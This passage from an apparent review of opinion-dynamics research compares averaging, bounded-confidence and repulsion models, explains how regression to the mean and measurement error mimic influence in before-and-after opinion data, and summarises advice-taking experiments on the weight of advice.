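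A researcher who fits one straight line through all the change scores will miss the pattern. Suppose bounded confidence is true, with w = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, and everyone answers without error. People then respond strongly to the minority of partners whose opinions are within ε of their own, but the fitted slope is only about 0.014, which looks like negligible influence on everybody.

Under a bounded-confidence model with evenly spread stances and random partners, the change score would correlate with the partner gap at about 0.16 and with the initial stance at about −0.12, compared with 1 and −0.71 under DeGroot. Both correlations shrink by the same factor, so their ratio does not reveal the bound. It is more informative to compare the share of the gap that people close at each distance, which several experiments on estimates and attitudes have measured.

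### Influence that fades, and bounds that differ

Few people would expect influence to stop at one exact distance. Starnini and colleagues describe a version of the model that replaces the cut-off with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve on which influence is high for close partners and low for distant ones. In other versions, influence starts to fall as soon as opinions differ. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, multiply each person's DeGroot weights by exp(−γ × distance) and rescale them to add up to 1. At γ = 0 distance has no effect, and a larger γ shifts more weight to partners with closer opinions. The same weights can replace the fixed ones in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

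For a pair who would otherwise weight both stances equally, this formula gives

w = 1/(1 + exp(γ × distance)).

With γ = 5, the share of the gap that a person closes falls from 0.38 at a distance of 0.1 to 0.08 at a distance of 0.5. The person moves 0.038 in both cases, because the smaller share applies to a larger gap. Movement in points rises and then falls as partners get more distant, so someone who compared only these two distances might conclude that distance has no effect.

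Probine and colleagues also use a version in which the weight on a person's own stance is fixed, and distance affects only how the remaining weight is divided among other people. With a single partner, that partner gets all the remaining weight, so the person closes the same share of the gap whatever its size. A study of one-to-one conversations therefore cannot test this version.

Average influence can also fade with distance when every individual has a sharp cut-off, provided the cut-offs differ. If personal bounds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, then 80% of people respond to a partner 0.1 away, half respond at 0.25 and nobody responds beyond 0.5. The average share of the gap closed falls in a straight line from w to zero, although each person's influence weight stays at w up to their own cut-off. Researchers can't distinguish this pattern from a smooth decline in everyone using average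 change scores alone. They would need several conversations per person, with partners at different distances.

Personal bounds also matter for groups. Weisbuch and colleagues simulated 192 people with a bound of 0.2 and 8 open-minded people with a bound of 0.4. Two large camps formed first, with opinions near 0.35 and 0.75. The open-minded people kept listening to both camps and slowly drew them together, until all 200 people agreed after about 60 meetings each. In another simulation, each person's bound started at 0.5 and shrank as they gained experience of other views. Most people ended in two clusters, at 0.42 and 0.60, whereas a constant bound of 0.5 would have produced agreement. If bounds shrink in this way, the first conversations about a topic should have more effect than later ones.

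Bounds can also be lopsided. Hegselmann and Krause found that if people listen further to the right than to the left, the whole group tends to shift right. For one person in the interior of an evenly spread population, the expected change per conversation is w/2 times the difference between the squares of the two bounds. With bounds of 0.25 upward and 0.1 downward and w = 0.5, that is 0.013 upward, which is more than the person at 0 moved in the earlier example. Hegselmann and Krause also considered people who listen further in the direction they already lean, which would push people on both sides outward.

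Until recently, many researchers expected opinions to settle eventually even in groups whose members have different confidence bounds. Etesami and Touri (2026), in *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge*, disproved this with a six-person example. Two people sit at opposite ends of the scale and hear nobody else, two have bounds of 0.25, and two have bounds of 0.59. Each person with the widest bound hears someone on the far side until that person drifts out of range, then moves back toward their own side. There they draw a neighbour inward. Because the arrangement is symmetric, the person on the far side also moves inward and comes back within range. The cycle takes ten rounds and repeats forever.

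*Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics* (Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin, 2026) gives a similar example, with 53 people and a cycle of 55 rounds, in which the bounds belong to the speaker instead of the listener. In both examples, the cycling continues after small changes in the initial stances. A person's stance could in principle swing back and forth without any error in their answers, though how often such cycles arise is still unknown.

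### Repulsion

Under a rival hypothesis, distant partners push each other's opinions further apart instead of having no effect. In a model by Jager and Amblard (2005), which Starnini and colleagues describe, two people whose opinions are within a distance ε move closer, as in Deffuant's model. Beyond a second, larger threshold r, they move apart by a share w of the gap, and between ε and r neither opinion changes. When the two thresholds coincide, the only possible outcomes are full agreement and two opposed camps.

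If a person at 0.4 meets a partner at 0.95, with w = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and r = 0.5, DeGroot averaging moves the person up by 0.275, bounded confidence leaves them where they are, and repulsion moves them down by 0.275. With partners drawn at random from an evenly spread population, the expected changes are 0.05 upward, zero, and about 0.03 downward. The last figure is small because only one partner in ten is far enough away to repel.

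Repulsion cannot be observed in people who are already at the end of the scale they would move towards. A person at 0 who is repelled by a partner at 0.9 cannot move further away, and modellers usually reset any stance that leaves the scale to the nearest endpoint. On a questionnaire, this person gives the same extreme answer as before, which is also what bounded confidence predicts. A test of repulsion therefore needs people with moderate stances who meet partners far away on the other side.

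For one conversation with a random partner, in a population whose stances are evenly spread from 0 to 1, the models make these predictions:

| Model | Average change of a person at the end of the scale | Small partner gap | Large partner gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | Inward by w/2 | Closes a share w | Closes the same share w |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, first conversation (s = susceptibility) | Inward by sw/2 | Closes a share sw | Closes the same share sw |
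| Bounded confidence, one bound ε up to 0.5 | Inward by wε²/2 | Closes a share w | No movement |
| Bounded confidence, personal bounds | Inward, further if many people have wide bounds | Most people close a share w | Only people with wide bounds move |
| Smoothly fading influence | Inward, but less than if the small-gap share applied to every partner | Closes the largest share | Closes a small share |
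| Attraction within ε up to 0.5, repulsion beyond r | Inward by wε²/2, since the scale blocks outward moves | Closes a share w | Moves away, if the scale leaves room |

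## Separating real change from measurement error

The predictions in the last two sections assume that people report their stances without error. Unreliable answers look like moderation and partner influence to a degree that depends on the *retest correlation* ρ, the correlation between two measurements of the same people's stance when nothing happens in between.

### Regression without convergence

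In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Galton compared the heights of 928 adult children with the average height of their two parents. Children of parents of a given height were on average two thirds as far from the population average as their parents, while parents of children of a given height were only one third as far from it as their children. The fractions differ because the average of two people's heights has half the variance of one person's height. Galton thought the children regressed because remote ancestors diluted their parents' contribution. The parents regressed only because people of ordinary height are so numerous that a very tall man is more likely to be the unusually tall son of fairly ordinary parents than the typical son of very tall ones.

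The numerical reason applies to opinions too. Suppose 100 people answer the same question twice and discuss it with nobody in between. Sixty always give the same answer: 15 tick 4, 30 tick 5 and 15 tick 6. Another 20 hesitate between 4 and 5, and 20 hesitate between 5 and 6. Each time, those who hesitate are equally likely to tick either answer. On average, the results look like this:

| First answer | People | Second answer 4 | Second answer 5 | Second answer 6 | Average second answer |
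|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 50 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 5.8 |

Of the 25 people who first tick 6, ten (40%) are hesitating, and half of those ten tick a lower number on the retest. The 40% figure is plausible. *Primer on Regression Artifacts* (Kenny, 1999), a summary of a book Kenny wrote with the psychologist Donald Campbell, suggests that perhaps 40% of people classified as extreme are not really extreme. The retest correlation in this group is 0.8, and people who start one point from the group's mean finish 0.8 points from it on average.

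The group does not converge, however. Both times, 25 people tick 4, 50 tick 5 and 25 tick 6, because for every person who moves down from 6, someone who first ticked 5 moves up. Galton described the same balance between a "concentrative" process and a "dispersive" one. When the spread is equal at both times, differences between the average second answers for each starting stance account for ρ² of the variance in second answers (64% here), and the scatter around those averages accounts for the other 36%.

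Overlooking the scatter leads to false claims of convergence. In *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933), Secrist concluded that all companies were becoming mediocre. Kelly and Price (2005) report that Hotelling pointed out the error the same year, but prominent economists were still repeating it in 2000. A fall in the standard deviation of stances is therefore better evidence of convergence than a tendency for extreme people to become more moderate.

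Hesitation is only one possible source of regression. *Ignoring regression to the mean leads to unsupported conclusion about obesity* points out that regression can occur even if both measurements are exact. A person's opinion may really differ between Monday and Tuesday because of their mood or something they read. Here, "measurement error" covers such temporary changes as well as careless answers.

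### Two correlations that need no influence

If nothing but error changes and the variance σ² is the same both times, the covariance between the two answers is ρσ². The covariance of the change score with the initial stance is therefore ρσ² − σ², or −(1 − ρ)σ². The variance of the change score is 2(1 − ρ)σ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation of change score with initial stance = −√((1 − ρ)/2).

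For ρ = 0.8 this is −0.32. The answers of the 100 people in the table give exactly that value, even though 80 of them gave the same answer both times.

*Mathematical coupling* occurs when one of two compared quantities forms part of the other, as the initial stance forms part of the change score. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, discuss the extreme case in which the two measurements are unrelated (ρ = 0). The correlation between initial stance and change is then −0.71. A DeGroot group with random partners and error-free answers has the same correlation, so researchers cannot tell from this number alone whether people averaged their opinions perfectly or ticked answers at random.

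The partner gap produces a similar artefact. If partners are random and nobody influences anybody, the partner's stance is unrelated to the change score. But the person's own initial stance sits inside the gap with a minus sign, so the covariance between change score and gap is +(1 − ρ)σ². The gap has a variance of 2σ², and therefore

correlation of change score with partner gap = √(1 − ρ)/2.

For ρ = 0.8 this is about 0.22. Any correlation reported between change and partner gap, in people or language-model agents, should be compared with this value instead of zero.

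Error also distorts the influence weight. If a researcher regresses the change score on the partner gap alone, and the error is independent of everything else, the expected slope is

ρw + (1 − ρ)/2.

The estimated weight is a weighted average of the true w and one half. With ρ = 0.8, a true w of 0 is estimated as 0.10, 0.2 as 0.26, and 0.7 as 0.66. Most realistic weights are below one half, so the estimate usually overstates influence.

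The relative size of the two correlations is a rough indicator of partner influence. With error alone, the correlation with the initial stance is larger in absolute value (0.32 against 0.22). Under error-free averaging, the order reverses (0.71 against 1). For ρ = 0.8, the two are equal when w is about 0.18. A real pull toward the group's mean also makes the initial stance the stronger predictor, so this comparison can't distinguish that pull from error.

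Oldham (1962) proposed a test that avoids the coupling problem by correlating the difference between the two measurements with their average instead of with the first measurement. This correlation is zero whenever the spread is the same both times, whatever the value of ρ, so the test detects whether a group converged or spread out. It cannot identify the cause, since partner influence and a pull toward the middle both reduce the spread. It can also miss a real effect. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025) shows that the spread increases if an experience affects people differently for reasons unrelated to their starting point. That increase could cancel the narrowing that a discussion produces.

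### The ends of the scale

Floor and ceiling effects arise because nobody can answer below 1 or above 6. Suppose four people's underlying opinions are at 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a discussion makes each of them one point more favourable. They then report 4, 5, 6 and 6. The standard deviation of their answers falls from 1.12 to 0.83, and the most extreme person's answer changes least. Oldham's test would register a real reduction in spread, caused only by the ceiling.

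The same problem complicates a dispute in stroke medicine over the "proportional recovery rule", which states that most patients regain about 70% of the movement they have lost. Like an influence weight, the rule describes a fixed share of a gap. To test methods for distinguishing the rule from its rivals, Goldsmith and colleagues simulated patients who would all make roughly the same large gain on a test, except that scores could not exceed 66. Patients who started with high scores reached that maximum and so gained less, which the rule would also predict.

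The ends of the scale also make the gap between partners depend on the initial stance. A person who answers 6, the top of the scale, cannot meet a partner with a higher answer, and any error in that 6 can only have raised it. The same limit applies when experimenters invent the other opinion. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, generated fictitious group ratings up to two points from each participant's own. When a rating would have fallen off the scale, they reversed its direction, so a participant who answered 5 and should have seen a group rating of 7 saw a 3 instead.

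The steps between the ends of a scale may also be uneven. Carpentras and Quayle (2021), in *The sensitivity of the Deffuant model to measurement error*, simulated 200 people under Deffuant's bounded-confidence rule, with and without errors in their initial opinions. Rounding opinions to a scale with four or more points barely affected the predictions. Random noise made them worse by up to 40% on their measure, and uneven steps by up to 80%. A six-point scale therefore has enough points, provided its steps are roughly equal.

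Uneven steps are hard to recognise in real data. Carpentras and Quayle compare two overlapping questionnaires on trust in science. People who scored 6 on one averaged 6 on the other, but people who scored 10 averaged only 7. Carpentras and Quayle attribute this to distortion, but regression to the mean would also lower the second score of people selected for a high first score.

### One equation for the competing models

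A regression of the final stance on both initial stances puts most of these explanations into one equation:

final stance = a × own initial stance + b × partner's initial stance + c.

This is the change-score equation from the section on averaging models with the person's initial stance added back to both sides. With random partners, the coefficients should be as follows:

| Process | a | b | c |
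|---|---|---|---|
| No change and no error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Measurement error only | ρ | 0 | (1 − ρ) × group mean |
| DeGroot, no error | 1 − w | w | 0 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, first conversation, no error | 1 − sw | sw | 0 |
| Pull of strength k toward a centre, no error | 1 − k | 0 | k × centre |
| DeGroot with measurement error | ρ(1 − w) | ρw | (1 − ρ) × group mean |

Testing bounded confidence requires fitting the equation separately to pairs with close opinions and pairs with distant ones. The coefficients should match the DeGroot row for pairs within the confidence bound and the no-change row for pairs beyond it.

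The partner coefficient b estimates w accurately if participants respond to an exact number on a screen, but it is too small by the factor ρ if the partner's recorded stance also contains error. Pure DeGroot averaging requires a and b to add up to 1 and c to be zero. If a and b add up to less than 1, a natural reading is that something pulls people toward the middle.

Measurement error causes the same shortfall. In the earlier example of a pull toward 4.5, the change-score equation had coefficients of −0.5 and 0.3 and a constant of 0.9, so a is 0.5 in the present equation. But people who only average, with a w of 0.375 and a retest correlation of 0.8, would produce exactly these three numbers if the group's mean were 4.5. Two measurements per person are not enough to distinguish between these explanations without further information.

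### Random partners and shuffled partners

Random pairing protects the partner coefficient. When people choose like-minded partners, the partner's stance contains information about the person's own usual view. Someone who carelessly ticks 6 but talks to a friend at 5 probably belongs near 5, and will tend to return there whether or not the friend has any influence. If the partners' reported stances correlate at r, error alone gives a partner coefficient of

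r(1 − ρ)/(1 − r²).

With r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, the false coefficient is 0.13, which would look like modest influence even though the regression controls for the initial stance. Kenny notes that, in general, matching people on a first measurement, or adjusting for it statistically, removes only part of the difference between them. Pairing people at random makes both r and the false coefficient zero, but the correlation of 0.22 remains because the partner gap still includes the person's own stance.

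A researcher can check for that artefact by *shuffling partners*, which means reassigning each person someone else's partner from the same topic and repeating the analysis many times. Shuffling removes partner influence but keeps measurement error and any general pull toward the middle, since neither of these depends on whom a person met. With ρ = 0.8 and w = 0.2, the slope of change on partner gap should be about 0.26 for the real pairs and 0.18 for the shuffled ones. In the equation with both initial stances, the shuffled partner coefficients should center on zero, and their spread indicates how large a coefficient could be by chance.

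Shuffling people's *final stances* to represent "no effect" is a mistake. If a discussion changes nothing, people's answers before and after it should still correlate strongly, but shuffling makes them unrelated and produces the correlation of −0.71. Fontanari and Santos criticise studies that use such a comparison.

### A group that never talks

A comparison group can show how much regression to expect. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends either a control group or a period without any intervention. In an opinion study, some participants would skip the discussion and answer twice, at the same interval as the others. Their own-stance coefficient estimates ρ, and their shortfall includes the effects of being asked twice and of any news in between.

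Schnuerch and colleagues used this design to follow up on Yu and Chen's finding that people seemed to conform to ratings they had never seen. Fifty-four women rated 180 faces from 1 to 6, then rated them again. Half saw a fictitious group rating after each first rating. For the other half, the computer generated a group rating but never displayed it.

Both halves appeared to move toward the group rating, which confirmed the artefact. But the effect was significantly larger among those who had seen the group rating, with a generalized eta squared of 0.66 against 0.50 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Regression to the mean should have been equal in the two halves, so the difference is good evidence of real influence. Yu and Chen's experiments could not have detected such influence, because their participants never saw a group rating.

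To correct individual scores, Schnuerch and colleagues used the group without feedback to predict the rating change from the initial rating, then subtracted this prediction from each change in the group with feedback. They preferred this to controlling for the initial rating because people who have just given an extreme answer may pay more attention to what others think, so controlling for that rating could remove some real conformity along with the regression.

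Another study had a suitable comparison group but used it less fully. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2013), in *Quantifying the effects of social influence*, regressed changes in numerical guesses on the distance between each person's previous guess and the group's mean. That distance depends on the person's own guess, so the slope should be above zero even without influence. Mavrodiev and colleagues saw no particular relationship among participants who had received no information about other people's guesses. That is reassuring, but they tested the main slope against zero when they should have tested it against the slope among these participants.

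To test whether discussion makes people milder regardless of partner, researchers must compare the silent group with people who talked. If ρ = 0.8, a shortfall of 0.20 in the silent group and 0.28 among those who talked would suggest that talking adds a pull toward milder opinions. The strength of that pull would be the difference, 0.08, divided by ρ, or 0.1. The partner coefficient then shows whether there is also partner influence.

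### Asking more than once before the discussion

Fontanari and Santos stress that the error variance cannot be estimated from one answer before a discussion and one after it. A second answer before the discussion solves this. Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) recommends using one of the two early answers to calculate the change score and the other as the predictor. A careless tick in one early answer then affects either the change score or the predictor, but not both. If there is only measurement error, the change score is uncorrelated with the predictor and with a partner gap calculated from it. If there is influence, the slope on that gap is ρw, and the correlation between the two early answers estimates ρ.

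The method assumes that the errors on the two early occasions are independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes them look more reliable than they are. Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour*, dealt with this problem by hiding the repetition. Their participants estimated quantities in pictures, such as the percentage of one colour, and revised their estimates after seeing those of five others. In a control experiment, ten pictures appeared twice in a series of 30. The second time, the computer shifted the other five estimates so that they were as far from the participant's own as they had been the first time.

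People still revised their estimates differently the second time. The researchers calculated that this inconsistency accounted for more than two thirds of their averaging model's prediction error. A model can therefore predict individuals badly even if its rule is nearly right. Attitudes are harder to test this way, because most people would notice if they were asked the same question about euthanasia twice.

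Researchers can also reduce the error by asking several questions about the same issue and averaging the answers. *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) defines reliability as the share of the variance in answers that comes from true differences in opinion, and notes that averaging several items increases it. If four questions each have a reliability of 0.5 and their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of 0.8. However, the average measures a general attitude to euthanasia, while the discussion may have been about one particular statement.

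### Correcting for unreliability

Once ρ is known, dividing both a and b by ρ recovers the coefficients that error-free answers would have given. In the example, coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375, which add up to 1, so the apparent pull disappears. A similar correction by Blomqvist (1977) recovers the true slope of change on the initial value. Fontanari and Santos find that the corrected slope is unbiased but varies so much in small samples that the uncorrected slope can be more dependable.

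A more popular method, by Berry and colleagues (1984), seems to avoid the need for ρ by using the correlation between answers before and after the treatment. But a discussion that changes people's minds also lowers that correlation, and the method treats the reduction as measurement error. Suppose people answer without error and move halfway to a random partner. The true slope of change on initial stance is −0.5, and the correlation between initial and final stances is 0.71. The method adds 1 − 0.71 to the slope and gives −0.21, although there was no error to correct. Fontanari and Santos recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and judging it against the known reliability of the measurements. In an opinion study, the retest correlation therefore has to come from a group that has no discussion or from asking people more than once before the discussion.

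### Topics with a lopsided opinion

Researchers can also use statements on which opinion is lopsided to distinguish a pull toward the scale's midpoint from measurement error, which draws second answers toward the group's mean. In a group with a mean of 4.5 and a ρ of 0.8, error alone gives a constant of 0.9 and a shortfall of 0.2. Dividing the constant by the shortfall gives a centre of 4.5. Adding a pull of strength 0.1 toward 3.5 changes the constant to 1.16, the shortfall to 0.28 and the apparent centre to 4.14.

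The group's mean is an even simpler check. Measurement error doesn't change it on average, and neither does averaging with random partners when everyone has the same w. The pull in this example would lower the mean from 4.5 to 4.4. If the mean fell by that much in the groups that talked but not in the silent group, that would be evidence of real moderation. The lack of a fall would be weaker evidence against moderation, because a second process could offset the pull. For instance, if people with extreme views are harder to influence, those at 6 will move less than others move toward them, which will raise the group's mean.

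### The share of the gap closed, by distance

None of these checks distinguishes DeGroot averaging from bounded confidence. To do that, researchers need to plot the share of the gap that people close against the size of the gap. Individual shares are erratic because, when partners start one point apart, a one-point measurement error counts as closing 100% or −100% of the gap. It is better to group pairs by distance, add up the movement toward the partner in each group, and divide by the total distance between partners in that group.

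Even then, in a group with symmetric opinions, error alone gives a share of (1 − ρ)/2 at every distance, or 10% for ρ = 0.8. The DeGroot model also predicts a constant share. Under bounded confidence, the share should drop beyond ε, but only to about 10% in this example, and error in the stances will make the drop more gradual. The silent group can supply the right baseline if the researcher randomly assigns its members imaginary partners and calculates the same shares.

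People who are further apart also tend to hold more extreme views. On the six-point scale, only people at 1 and 6 can be five points apart. If people with extreme views are more stubborn, the share will fall with distance even if distance itself has no effect. The fairest comparison is therefore among people who start from the same stance. Those at 5, for example, can meet partners anywhere from one to four points below them.

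## Experiments with numerical estimates and advice

In advice experiments, a participant estimates a quantity such as a date, sees a partner's estimate and then gives a final answer. Researchers can choose the partner's estimate, so they can easily compare partners whose estimates are near or far from the participant's own. The partner's estimate usually comes without arguments, so the results show how people combine two numbers, which is only part of what happens in a conversation.

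### Measuring the influence weight directly

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked undergraduates for the dates of historical events. In the sample question, a student has put the opening of the Suez Canal at 1905 and then learns that "advisor K" put it at 1830. Suppose the student's final answer is 1880. The student has moved 25 of the 75 years toward the advisor, which is a *weight of advice* of one third:

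weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

The weight of advice is the change score divided by the partner gap, so it is the influence weight w, measured separately for each answer. It is 0 if people keep their first estimate and 1 if they adopt the advice. Psychologists call this experimental setup the judge–advisor system, and the judge is the person who revises their estimate.

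Regression to the mean is a smaller problem here than in before-and-after surveys. Yaniv showed judges their first estimate again when asking for the second, so they couldn't drift simply because they had forgotten it. In some experiments, a computer creates the advice by adding a set amount to the judge's first estimate or subtracting it. An error in the first estimate then shifts the advice by the same amount, so the gap between the two doesn't change. A judge who would have lowered the estimate by ten years even without advice will seem to follow lower advice and resist higher advice, but these effects cancel if both kinds of advice are equally common. They don't cancel in this way when the advice comes from other people's real estimates, because a judge who starts far too high will mostly receive lower advice.

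### How far people move

Thirty students took part in Yaniv's first experiment. Each dated 15 events from the past 300 years and then saw, for each event, an estimate drawn at random from a pool of 50 that earlier students had made. Yaniv paid the students a bonus for every final answer with a below-average error, which gave them a reason to use the advice well. The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave the advisors less than half the weight. Their own accuracy did not justify this, since their first estimates were off by 56 years on average and the advisors' by 50.

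Students whose first estimates were relatively accurate gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the rest. Yaniv explains both findings by arguing that people can recall the reasons for their own estimate but cannot see the advisor's, and that those who know more about a subject have more reasons to recall.

Later studies found similar weights. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon et al., 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 0.37 when judges had only neutral information about the advisor, such as that the advisor was another participant. It was 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The judges' age, gender and culture made no difference. A DeGroot model can accommodate the effect of the advisor's reputation because its weights can differ between pairs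 of people, but no single value of w will describe people in general.

### Keeping, compromising and adopting

The average weight on advice is about a third, but most people do not move a third of the way toward it. According to Himmelstein (2022), Soll and Larrick pointed out in 2009 that weights cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats their warning that the mean can make a mixture of strategies look like a weighted average. Himmelstein therefore models each revision in two steps. The judge first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise, and then, only when compromising, sets a weight between 0 and 1.

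Yaniv's data show the same mixture. Of the 450 answers in the first experiment, 58% had a weight of about 0.3 or less and 22% had a weight of about 0.7 or more, which leaves only 20% near an even split.

Two later experiments counted the responses. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, had 59 people answer 15 general-knowledge questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer and confidence level of a randomly chosen earlier participant. Chacoma and Zanette (2015), in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, gave 20 questions to 85 science and engineering students in Argentina. They showed the students computer-generated answers but attributed them either to one earlier participant or to the average of a group.

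| Experiment | Kept their answer | Compromised | Adopted the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moussaïd and colleagues | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| Chacoma and Zanette, one person's answer | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| Chacoma and Zanette, a group's average | 53% | 38% | 9% |

Chacoma and Zanette's students closed about 60% of the gap when they compromised. For answers attributed to one person, the average weight was therefore about 0.14 + (0.25 × 0.6), or 0.29. This is close to Yaniv's figure, although most of the students kept their original answers.

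If the chances that people keep their opinion, compromise or adopt their partner's don't depend on distance, the average change is still a constant share of the gap, as the DeGroot model predicts for one conversation. The model's predictions about convergence are less reliable. In a large group where 30% of people adopt a random partner's opinion outright and the other 70% keep their own, the average weight is 0.3. But the spread of opinions stays the same on average, because people copy existing opinions, and copy extreme ones as readily as moderate ones. The spread in a large group shrinks only to the extent that people compromise.

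Chacoma and Zanette simulated 10,000 people using the response rates from their experiment, which imply an average weight of about 0.2 between equally confident people. The standard deviation of opinions halved after about 16 encounters per person. If everyone had instead closed exactly a fifth of the gap every time, it would have halved after about four.

### How the weight changes with distance

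In Yaniv's third experiment, 76 judges answered 24 questions each. The computer generated advice at three distances from each judge's first estimate, half of it earlier than the estimate and half later. In this table, the average movement is the weight multiplied by the average distance.

| Distance of the advice | Weight, more accurate judges | Average movement | Weight, less accurate judges | Average movement |
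|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 years | 0.31 | 5 years | 0.38 | 7 years |
| 40–45 years | 0.28 | 12 years | 0.34 | 15 years |
| 70–75 years | 0.23 | 17 years | 0.30 | 22 years |

The weight judges gave to advice fell by about a quarter from the nearest advice to the farthest, while the number of years they moved their estimates roughly tripled. If all the judges had shared a confidence bound of, say, 50 years, the farthest advice would not have moved them at all. Either influence that fades smoothly with distance or bounds that differ from person to person could produce the mild decline in weight.

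Yaniv's second experiment, in which 48 people received real estimates as advice, had more mixed results. Among the more accurate judges, the weight given to advice fell from 0.33 to 0.17 as the average distance rose from 24 to 94 years. Among the less accurate judges, the weight was 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49 at the three distances, which looks more like a constant weight of one half.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, suspected that three categories of distance were too coarse to show the true pattern. Their six experiments involved 344 students, who estimated distances between European capitals, the calories in various foods or dates in German history. In most of the experiments, the advice differed from the judge's own estimate by a set percentage, which ranged from 5% to 75% or 150%. The curve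 that Schultze and colleagues fitted to the combined data gives roughly these values:

| Difference between advice and first estimate | Weight of advice | Movement, as a share of the first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 1% |
| 20% | 0.27 | 5% |
| 64% (the peak) | 0.32 | 20% |
| 150% | 0.27 | 40% |

The decline beyond the peak was statistically significant in three of the six experiments but not in the combined data. Judges moved further as the distance grew, up to the largest distance tested, where the advisor's estimate was two and a half times their own. This held even when judges believed their advisor had ranked only 78th out of 100. A confidence bound could still exist at larger distances, but a constant weight of about 0.3 is a fair approximation over most of this range.

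In the experiment on historical dates, judges ignored the closest advice about 80% of the time and more distant advice about 40% of the time. This low weight on close advice fits neither a constant weight nor any form of bounded confidence, because under these models people never close a smaller share of a small gap than of a larger one. Close advice did make judges more confident. Schultze and colleagues infer that people treat a small difference as agreement and so see no need to adjust.

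Rounding may also contribute. Someone who estimates 1,000 kilometres, receives advice of 1,050 and gives it a weight of one third would move to 1,017, but a person who thinks in round numbers may well stay at 1,000. The six-point attitude scale has the same problem, since a third of a one-point gap is too small to report. A researcher using that scale could find little influence between people who nearly agree, even if their underlying opinions had moved exactly as the DeGroot model predicts.

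### Distance or confidence

Moussaïd and colleagues also found that most people kept their own answer when the other person's differed from it by less than about 30%. Influence was strongest when the difference was between about 30% and 110%, and weaker when the difference was larger. In the 30% to 110% range, most people compromised if the other person was at least as confident as they were.

Moussaïd and colleagues regard this weakening as consistent with bounded confidence. The fit is loose, because most people still compromised with a very distant answer if its source was much more confident than they were. A model with one fixed ε cannot reproduce that. The bound would have to widen with the partner's confidence, and the model would also need a minimum distance below which people keep their own answer.

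These rules can also lead a group to a different result than simple averaging would. Moussaïd and colleagues simulated 52 people who met in random pairs for 300 rounds, starting from the answers and confidence levels in their data. Most of the simulated people came to share one opinion, but it was unrelated to the average of the initial opinions. Their opinions converged on that of a very confident individual or of a cluster of unsure people who happened to agree.

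Chacoma and Zanette confirmed that confidence matters. Students with the highest possible confidence always kept their answer if the other person supposedly had the lowest. The study did not confirm that distance matters, since the gap between the two answers hardly affected whether students kept their own, compromised or adopted the other person's. Chacoma and Zanette conclude that this conflicts with bounded-confidence models.

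Their design weakens that conclusion, because the computer drew every "other" answer from within 20% of the truth. A student whose answer was far from the other one was usually also far from the truth, and may have sensed that the other figure was more plausible. Moussaïd and colleagues showed people real answers, some of them wildly wrong, so a large difference was more often due to the other person's mistake. This could explain why distance reduced influence in one experiment but not the other.

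Another problem is that Chacoma and Zanette looked for an effect by comparing the average signed difference between the two answers for each type of response. A bound that works equally in both directions would narrow the range of differences at which people compromise but leave the average near zero. Their better evidence against a sharp bound is that the ranges for the three responses overlapped heavily.

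### Several opinions and several rounds

The result closest to a hard bound comes from experiments in which people see several opinions at once, as agents do in the Hegselmann–Krause model. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, showed judges two, four or eight estimates and found that the judges greatly discounted those far from their own. According to Schultze and colleagues, the judges' answers fitted a strategy of ignoring the most distant estimates and averaging the rest.

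Such a strategy does not require a fixed ε. A judge who always drops the two most distant of eight opinions will drop them whether they are 20 years away or 200. A researcher could tell the two rules apart by showing people the same opinion twice, once among opinions closer to their own and once among more distant ones. People who apply a fixed bound should treat it the same way both times, while people who drop whatever is farthest away should ignore it only when the others are closer.

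Vande Kerckhove and colleagues tested how well an averaging model predicts the way people revise their estimates over several rounds. In their main experiment, 654 people recruited online took part in groups of six. They estimated colours or the number of objects in pictures, and revised each estimate twice. In the model, each person moves a certain share of the way to the group's mean, and this share can differ between the first and second revisions.

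The researchers fitted the same two weights for everybody and used the model to predict the final estimates of people whose data they had not used in the fitting. The error was 31% smaller for colours and 18% smaller for objects than when they assumed that nobody changes. Weights fitted to each person separately predicted less accurately than this assumption unless the researchers had data on more than five of the person's earlier pictures. Individual differences in w are therefore hard to use for prediction, even if they are real.

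The second revision brought people together less than the first. In the colour task, the median distance between a person's estimate and the group's mean fell by 24% in the first revision and 16% in the second. A DeGroot model in which everyone has the same constant weight predicts the same percentage both times. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues let the weight decline between rounds, and they suggest that if it keeps declining, groups may never agree.

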